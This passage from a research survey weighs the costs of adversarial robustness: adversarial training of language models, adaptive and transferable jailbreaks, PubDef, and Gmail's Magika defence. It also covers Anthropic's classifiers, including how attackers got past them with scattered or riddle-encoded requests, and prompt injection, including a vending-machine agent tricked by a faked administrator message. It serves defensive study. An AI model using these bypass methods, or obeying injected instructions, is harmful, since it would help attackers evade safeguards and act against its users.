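| Low-rank latent with smaller surrogate | 140 (15%) | 39 (26%) | 20 (33%) |

(The paper's appendix calls the R2D2 figures totals for the whole run, but 3,750 trillion operations would cover only about 20 search steps on one short review.)

The saving over latent training ranges from 16% on the largest model to 41% on the middle one. Measured time per step fell by 13% to 32%, and peak memory by 57% to 74%, so the method may be most useful to developers who are short of memory.

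The tests were fairly weak. GCG ran for only ten rounds on 100 examples, and on Qwen-2.5-3B a search over random suffixes did better than GCG, succeeding 38% of the time. That can be a sign of gradient masking, but the short GCG run could also explain it. Either way, the 26% in the table underestimates that model's vulnerability.

Training on real text, as R2D2 does, can work much better when the attacker controls a large part of the input, even though R2D2 looks inefficient in the table. In a task with inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, a ten-token suffix succeeded against the latent-trained model 88% of the time, compared with 52% for the low-rank version and 4% for the R2D2 model.

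### Adaptive attacks on the trained models

The 5.9% success rate against R2D2 was for GCG, the attack used in its training. Two months later, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against the same model on 50 harmful requests, counting an attack as successful only when GPT-4 gave the reply the highest possible score for harmfulness.

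One attack was adapted to each model and didn't use gradients. R2D2 was especially vulnerable to a style of prompt that its adversarial training hadn't covered. This kind of bypass is closest to an attack outside the allowed set, since R2D2 still resisted GCG suffixes but chatbot users can write other kinds of prompts.

Many other defences for language models have failed in a similar way. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed adaptive attacks against twelve recent defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the new attacks typically succeeded more than 90% of the time. According to Limbach and colleagues, the attacks also took a great deal of computation and manual work for each defence.

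Limbach and colleagues tried to automate this adaptation. Their attack learns from the target's replies and needs no access to its weights. They tested it on Llama-3-8B with and without adversarial training, allowed 512 attempts per request, and counted a request as a failure if any attempt succeeded:

| Version of Llama-3-8B | GCG | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 53% | 73% | 73% |
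| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 22% | 55% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 42% | 57% |

These results are for the 60 requests used to adapt the attack. On 40 new requests, it succeeded 45% of the time against the latent version and 53% against the continuous version, again more often than any earlier attack.

A developer who tested the continuous version only with GCG would have concluded that it was almost invulnerable. Adversarial training did help, since the new attack succeeded less often on the trained versions than on the original. But most of the protection that earlier tests seemed to show worked only against the attacks used in those tests.

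The true figures may be lower than the table suggests. An automated judge scored the replies, and the attack had learned from that judge's scores. A person checked a sample of replies from models other than the two adversarially trained ones and found that the judge had overstated success by as much as 213%.

### Do jailbreaks transfer between models?

The title of Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper describes their attacks as "universal and transferable". A universal suffix works for many requests, and a transferable suffix works on models it wasn't built on. If both properties held generally, an attacker could build one suffix on a free model and use it on any commercial system.

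Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, found that transfer was much less consistent. They built GCG suffixes using the combinations of models that had worked best in 2023 and tested them on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate over the plain request, so a model that already complied didn't count as a success for the attack.

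The suffixes worked on some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B, and failed on others. On the six models trained on people's or other models' comparisons of possible replies, the average increase was close to zero. Suffixes built on one of these six models didn't reliably transfer either, even between the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama 2. Two other automated attacks gave similarly inconsistent results.

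Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original settings and got similar success rates on the same models. But the 2023 results looked more general than they were, because the tests had mostly used open models without preference training.

Preference-trained models can still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded on every request against both versions of Llama 2 that Meade and colleagues tested. As with image classifiers, a failed transfer attack shows little about how a model would hold up against the strongest attack.

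*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tests 33 known jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 inputs, and collects ten replies to each input from each of 20 open models. It defines a jailbreak's strength as the average harmfulness of the source model's ten replies, and counts the jailbreak as successful on the target model if that model's most harmful reply scores above 0.5 out of 1.

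They also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly, and recorded each such pair. If G and G′ are the sets of pairs for the two models, the similarity is:

$$\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

The similarity score is 1 if the two models agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on none. The more similar the two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No two very similar models showed poor transfer, although some dissimilar models showed good transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights.

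Angell and colleagues didn't test adversarially trained language models, but Limbach and colleagues' results suggest that the pattern seen in image classifiers also holds for them. Attacks adapted to one robust language model transferred well to other robust models. Attacks adapted to a weakly defended model did badly against robust ones, and vice versa. A developer who tests a defended model only with jailbreaks from undefended ones may therefore overestimate its robustness, as happened when robust image classifiers were tested with attacks from ordinary surrogates.

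### Attacker and defender compute

A defence that doesn't stop every attack can still be useful if it makes attacks require enough computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured this by counting the operations an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. They compared GCG, PAIR and a set of ready-made prompt templates, allowing up to ten attempts or search steps per request. The table gives the average number of operations per request, in trillions, for two sizes of the chat model Qwen2.5.

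| Attack | 0.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

The larger model took much more effort to attack with GCG but only slightly more with templates, which still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten attempts. An attacker will choose the easiest method, so the effort GCG requires is a poor measure of how well the model is protected.

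The ratios in this table are more reliable than the absolute numbers. The formula for each attempt includes the computation used by the model that judges the reply. With the text lengths given in the paper, one judgement should take about 32 trillion operations, which is more than several of the published totals. Judging would also make up about nine-tenths of the computation for a template attempt on the 7-billion-parameter model, and an attacker could avoid it by reading the reply themselves.

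Extra safety training doesn't always make a model harder to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained further against adversarial prompts in natural language. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. R2D2, which was trained against GCG, improved less against PAIR. Like image classifiers trained against one kind of change, both models improved most against attacks similar to those in their training.

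None of the models in the study had R2D2, continuous or latent adversarial training, so the figure for the defender's compute has to come from another source. R2D2 takes 128 GPU-hours, enough for 384 GCG attacks at 20 minutes each. A developer trains the model once, and a popular model receives far more than 384 harmful requests, so the defence takes little compute by comparison if attackers keep using GCG. But other attacks are much faster. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, ten attempts with templates or PAIR took only about 10 to 20 seconds of GPU time per request.

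It is less clear whether attackers or defenders gain as models grow. Canale's trend for text classifiers suggests that a model 15 times as large would need about five times as much adversarial training to keep attack success equally low. In the Qwen2.5 comparison, over a similar increase in size, the effort required of the attacker rose 20-fold for GCG but less than threefold for templates and PAIR. Larger models would therefore favour the defender against GCG but favour an attacker who uses templates or PAIR. This comparison is rough because Canale's figures are for defended classifiers and the Qwen2.5 figures are for ordinary chat models.

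Other evidence also suggests that size alone offers little protection. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within families of models from 7 to 70 billion weights. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite similar findings by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), along with evidence that attacks improve steadily as attackers use more compute.

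That steady improvement doesn't carry over to transfer attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues built GCG suffixes on a small surrogate model and tried them on Qwen3-8B. (The paper is inconsistent about which surrogate it used, but its results section names the smallest Qwen2.5.) GCG succeeded on 99% of requests against the surrogate, while the transferred suffixes succeeded on 15% against Qwen3-8B. The transfer success rate rose during the first few search steps and then levelled off, so further computation on the surrogate barely helped the attacker.

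## Should defenders pay for worst-case robustness or for something narrower?

Full adversarial training prepares a model for the worst input change within the allowed limit, whether or not a real attacker could find it. Some researchers consider that worth the extra compute and lost accuracy. Others would train only against attacks that outsiders are likely to use, or rely on safeguards around the model.

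### The case for full adversarial training

Developers can easily misjudge what an attacker has access to. Gmail, for example, uses a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of each attachment, so that a PDF goes to the scanner for malicious PDFs. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a white-box attack on Magika, which was possible because Google had published the same weights that Gmail was running. By changing 13 bytes that don't affect how a file works, the researchers made Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats. With Gmail's permission, they removed the extension from a malicious PDF, altered a few bytes and got it past the scanners to their own account.

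Keeping the weights secret may not protect a model that was fine-tuned from a public one. Many companies fine-tune a public language model and offer the result only through an online service. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025) found that jailbreaks built on the public model transferred better to its fine-tuned versions than jailbreaks built on other models did. A company gains little by hiding which public model it used, since outsiders can often identify that model by querying the fine-tuned one.

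Attackers can also adapt to robust models by using robust surrogates. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks on a collection of 181 image classifiers. Against robust CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from ordinary surrogates raised the average error rate by 4.6 percentage points, while the best attack from a robust surrogate raised it by 17.2. A model's robust accuracy already accounts for both kinds of attack, so the developer doesn't have to guess which surrogate an attacker will choose.

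The main objection to training for worst-case robustness is the loss of clean accuracy. In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with the best adversarially trained one on RobustBench. The ordinary network classified 80.4% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, and the robust one 63.0%. Users experience that 17-point loss even if nobody ever attacks the system. Sitawarin and colleagues consider the loss unacceptable for most real products.

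Proponents of full adversarial training can reply that the loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on the model. Among the ImageNet models that Fenaux and colleagues used as targets, the 17 robust ones averaged 71.7% clean accuracy and the 68 ordinary ones averaged 75.8%, although the two groups had different designs. On CIFAR-10, the best robust models now exceed 93% clean accuracy. A developer can also download a robust model instead of training one.

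### PubDef: training against likely attacks

PubDef, Sitawarin and colleagues' method, defends against a less capable attacker, who uses public models to build known transfer attacks. It assumes that the developer keeps the target model's weights and training data secret, and that the attacker can't train or fine-tune a surrogate or make the many queries that a query-based attack needs. The limit on queries suits tasks such as logging in or detecting malware, where a failed attempt may get the attacker caught.

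Sitawarin and colleagues describe the contest between attacker and defender as a zero-sum game. The attacker picks one of *s* public models and one of *a* attack algorithms, which gives *s* × *a* possible moves. The defender picks a network, and its accuracy on the attacked images is the defender's score.

In a simple version, the attacker had four public models and could use only PGD. The defender trained four networks, one against each attack, and chose among them at random. When both sides chose with their best probabilities, the defender's average accuracy was 73.0%. A single network trained on all four attacks reached 90.4% to 96.3%, depending on the attack. One network can learn to resist several attacks, so the defender does not need to choose at random and often end up with a network trained against a different attack.

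PubDef therefore trains one network to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_i \pi_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y\big)\Big]$$

Here xᵢ is the image after attack i, and πᵢ is the probability that the attacker chooses that attack. No known method efficiently finds the best strategy for both sides in this version of the game. In practice, picking one attack at random for each update worked about as well as any other method.

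Full adversarial training requires new attacks on the images for every update. PubDef's attacks depend only on public models, whose weights never change, so a developer can compute all the attacked images in parallel before training and reuse them for later networks. Ensemble adversarial training had already used fixed networks this way, alongside attacks on the network in training.

If T is the time for one epoch of full adversarial training and N is the number of epochs, the two methods take:

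$$\text{PubDef: } 16T+0.2NT \qquad\qquad \text{full adversarial training: } NT$$

Generating four attacked copies of every training image from each of four public models takes 16T. Training a network on those images for 50 epochs takes another 10T, so PubDef takes 26T in total, compared with 50T for full adversarial training. Later networks can reuse the same attacked images, so a search over ten settings would take 116T instead of 500T.

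This count leaves out the training of the public models. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend using one from each of four groups: ordinary networks, networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, and networks trained to cope with corrupted images. Using more than one per group made little difference, but without the ℓ2 model, PubDef's accuracy under attack fell by 28.5 percentage points. So PubDef avoids some of the computation of adversarial training by using networks that others have already trained adversarially.

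For the main test, Sitawarin and colleagues combined each of 24 public models with each of 11 attack algorithms, giving 264 transfer attacks. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under whichever of these attacks worked best.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best adversarially trained model of the same design | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3%, 0.0% | 85.3%, 68.8% | 96.1%, 88.6% |
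| CIFAR-100 | 81.5%, 0.0% | 68.8%, 32.8% | 76.2%, 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4%, 0.0% | 63.0%, 36.2% | 78.6%, 63.0% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives PubDef's ImageNet accuracy under attack as about 62%. PubDef was trained on at most four of the 264 attacks, all four of them PGD. Attacks not used in training lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points more than the training attacks did on CIFAR-10, and by 7.6 points more on ImageNet. Different transfer attacks evidently have a lot in common.

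The 36.2% accuracy for adversarial training on ImageNet looks unusually low. A transfer attack lowered the robust network's accuracy by 27 points, whereas the strongest attack in Fenaux and colleagues' tests lowered the accuracy of robust ImageNet models by 8 points on average. One of the 24 public models may closely resemble the network under test, which could explain the larger drop. With a drop of 8 points, the robust network would have kept 55% accuracy, and PubDef's lead would have been 8 points instead of 27.

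### What happens when attackers do more?

PubDef gives no protection if the weights leak, since white-box PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%. It is also weak against query-based attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the Square attack with 1,000 queries cut PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network.

Adding a little random noise to every input raised PubDef's accuracy under the Square attack to 75.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6%. The combination beat adversarial training without noise on both measures. However, an attacker can average out the noise by making more queries, so this result depends on how strictly queries are limited.

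The Gmail study tests the other assumption, that attackers don't train their own surrogates. Nasr and colleagues first supposed that Gmail had retrained Magika from a different random start and kept the new weights secret. An attacker who trained one surrogate and changed 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a direct attack. With more surrogates, the attacker could look for changes that fooled all of them, and the success rate approached that of a direct attack.

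The researchers then had the target read slightly different parts of each file, without the attacker knowing which parts. This helped against an attacker who trained a single surrogate, but one who trained up to 4,096, each reading different parts, again succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues also tried what they call adversarial training, though it was closer to PubDef. They computed attacks on the public version of Magika and trained a private version to resist them. Clean accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the training attack could change 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it could change 15. Attacks that changed more bytes than the private version was trained to resist almost always succeeded. So PubDef's small loss of clean accuracy on photographs doesn't carry over to every task, and training against changes of a limited size gives little protection against an attacker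 who can alter a file freely.

PubDef's defenders can answer that it makes attacks take more work. Nasr and colleagues gathered 20 million files to train their surrogates, which is far more work than downloading a model. Magika is small enough that training hundreds of copies is practical, but training hundreds of ImageNet classifiers would take much more computation. Still, Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a determined attacker with enough money could probably do it.

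### Safeguards around the model

The third approach puts most of the protection outside the model. A developer can keep the weights secret, limit the number of queries, filter inputs and outputs, and restrict what the system can do if an attack succeeds.

Nasr and colleagues' final defence for Gmail divides the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads into blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with a secret key, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method. The private network learns to classify the scrambled bytes. Full encryption would make the data unreadable to the network, but one round leaves enough of the pattern intact for it to classify.

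An attacker who trained 512 surrogates with different keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only about 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Gmail now uses it. Attackers who can search for changes on the live system still do better than those who rely on surrogates, and anyone with the key and the weights can carry out a white-box attack. The method may also depend on how different file types are from one another, and Nasr and colleagues don't know whether it would work on harder tasks.

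Filters have become an important safeguard for language models. Anthropic protects Claude with classifiers that look for dangerous conversations, such as requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. The first version, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked the input and the output separately. Attackers got past both checks by scattering a harmful question across pieces of code, or by asking for an answer in riddles that looked harmless when read without the question.

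Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a replacement that reads each reply together with the request. To keep this affordable, it works in two stages:

1. A very simple classifier checks every exchange. It reads numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its reply, so it adds almost no work.
2. If the first score is high enough, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this stage.

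The new filters use 3.5% as much compute as the version they replaced. Anthropic reports that its first filters increased compute by 23.7%, so the new ones should add a little under 1%. In a month of real traffic, they would have refused 0.05% of requests.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get past the new filters. They found one high-risk attack, meaning one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Against the older system, 13 such attacks succeeded in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have expected to find three or four in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a one-in-eight chance of finding one or none. The test suggests that the new filters are more robust, but one success is too few to measure the improvement.

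One objection to using a filter is that it is another model attackers can fool. Skilled testers outside the main programme found attacks that got past an intermediate version on all the target questions, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. A developer can reply that an attack has to beat the filter and still leave the model able to give a useful answer. Two attacks that disguised the request and the reply cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49.0% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

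Restricting an agent's permissions doesn't require the developer to recognise an attack. This could have helped in an OpenAI experiment, where researchers used an automated attacker to trick an AI agent that ran a vending machine into selling expensive items for 50 cents. The attacker did this by faking a message from a trusted administrator. If ordinary software had checked who was allowed to change prices, the message could have fooled the agent without enabling it to change them. However, an agent with fewer permissions can do less for its users.

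### Is it better to hide the defence?

Since attackers do best when their surrogate resembles the target, a developer might gain something by not revealing whether a model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to measure how much. For one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet, the target's error rates were:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
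| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the developer announces that the model is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and causes errors on 36.4% of images. If the developer keeps the choice of model secret, the best strategy is to use an undefended model 21.5% of the time. The attacker can then cause errors on at most 36.1% of images with either surrogate, so secrecy lowers the error rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

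Revealing the choice made the developer worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, revealing it made the developer 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and no worse off on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues rightly conclude that openness can conflict with security, but the effect is tiny compared with the defence's own effect. In the table, a model that everyone knows to be undefended has an error rate 22 points higher than one that everyone knows to be defended.

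The developer could publish the probability of using each model without losing protection, as long as the attacker couldn't tell which model was in use. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best random strategy still works when the opponent knows the probabilities. Hiding the weights, or a key like Gmail's, gives far more protection than hiding the existence of a defence.

### What AI developers do

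The large AI companies combine adversarial training with other safeguards, and they don't expect either to be enough alone. Much of their recent work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) also describes it as a problem Google can't solve once and move on from.

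OpenAI has invested heavily in adversarial training. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, also called GPT-Red, to attack other models. It can edit one part of what an agent reads, such as a search result. It tries an attack on the agent, then revises it based on the result. During training, GPT-Red received a reward when an attack worked, and the agents received one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. The agents improved alongside GPT-Red, so it had to keep finding new attacks.

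Training the attacker model GPT-Red took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. If only one model benefited, training GPT-Red would roughly double the compute for that model's reinforcement learning stage, but OpenAI can reuse the attacks or GPT-Red itself.

The results depend on the test:

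- GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026).
- In new scenarios with instructions hidden in data, GPT-Red succeeded on fewer than 4% of attempts.
- On particularly strong attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%.

OpenAI found no loss of normal capabilities in its tests, whereas image classifiers trade some clean accuracy for robustness. But GPT-Red supplied many of the attacks for both training and testing, and other language models have done well against the attack they were trained on and badly against a new one. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in an outside collection of human-written attacks. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as far from solved, and OpenAI continues to use human testers, layered safeguards and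 monitoring.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning cut attack success by about 47%. But on one test, attacks succeeded 94.6% of the time against the trained model. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 without the training, and to 6.2% on the trained model. The warning accounted for most of the reduction on this test, and training made it somewhat more effective. Google also uses safeguards in the surrounding system and models that detect malicious instructions.

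Even this combination may not be enough for the most capable models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

### Comparing the options

The table compares the main options using the measurements above. Training compute is relative to ordinary training of the same network, with a ten-step attack and 50 epochs for the first two rows. The rows come from different tasks, so some of the accuracy figures can't be compared directly.

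| Option | Training compute | Added cost in use | Effect on ordinary inputs | Attacker it stops | Attacker it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial training, ImageNet | 7.7 times | None | Accuracy of 63.0% instead of 80.4% | Some attackers of every kind within the budget, even with the weights | One who makes larger or different changes |
| PubDef, ImageNet | About 4 times, then 1.5 for each further network | None | Accuracy of 78.6% instead of 80.4% | Most who rely on public models | One who trains surrogates, makes many queries or has the weights |
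| Secret-key scrambling, Gmail | About the same | Under a microsecond per file | Small loss of accuracy | Most who train copies of the public version | One who searches on the live system or has the key and weights |
| Anthropic's filters, Claude | Training for the separate filters | About 1% more compute | 0.05% of requests refused | Most who seek help with weapons | A skilled and patient one, or one with a harmful request on another topic |

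How much clean accuracy is worth giving up depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose that an ImageNet classifier receives a million images, and 1,000 of them come from attackers who use public surrogates. With Sitawarin and colleagues' figures, the expected errors are:

| Training | Errors on 999,000 ordinary images | Errors on 1,000 attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 195,800 | 1,000 |
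| PubDef | 213,800 | 370 |
| Full adversarial training | 369,600 | 638 |

PubDef prevents 630 successful attacks but causes about 18,000 extra errors on ordinary images, or 29 for each attack prevented. Full adversarial training prevents 362 and causes about 174,000 extra errors, or 480 for each attack prevented. It would be a poor choice for an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it could make sense where one successful attack does more harm than hundreds of errors on ordinary images.

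If the attackers have the weights, PubDef prevents none of the 1,000 attacks. A robust ResNet-50 classifies about 35% of images correctly under a white-box attack at 4/255, so full adversarial training would still prevent about 350. It would make roughly 500 extra errors for each attack prevented, almost the same as before.

The trade-off also changes when attacks are common, as they may be for a malware scanner. If one image in ten comes from an attacker using a public surrogate model, full adversarial training causes about four extra errors for each attack it prevents. At that rate, PubDef makes fewer total errors than the ordinary network.
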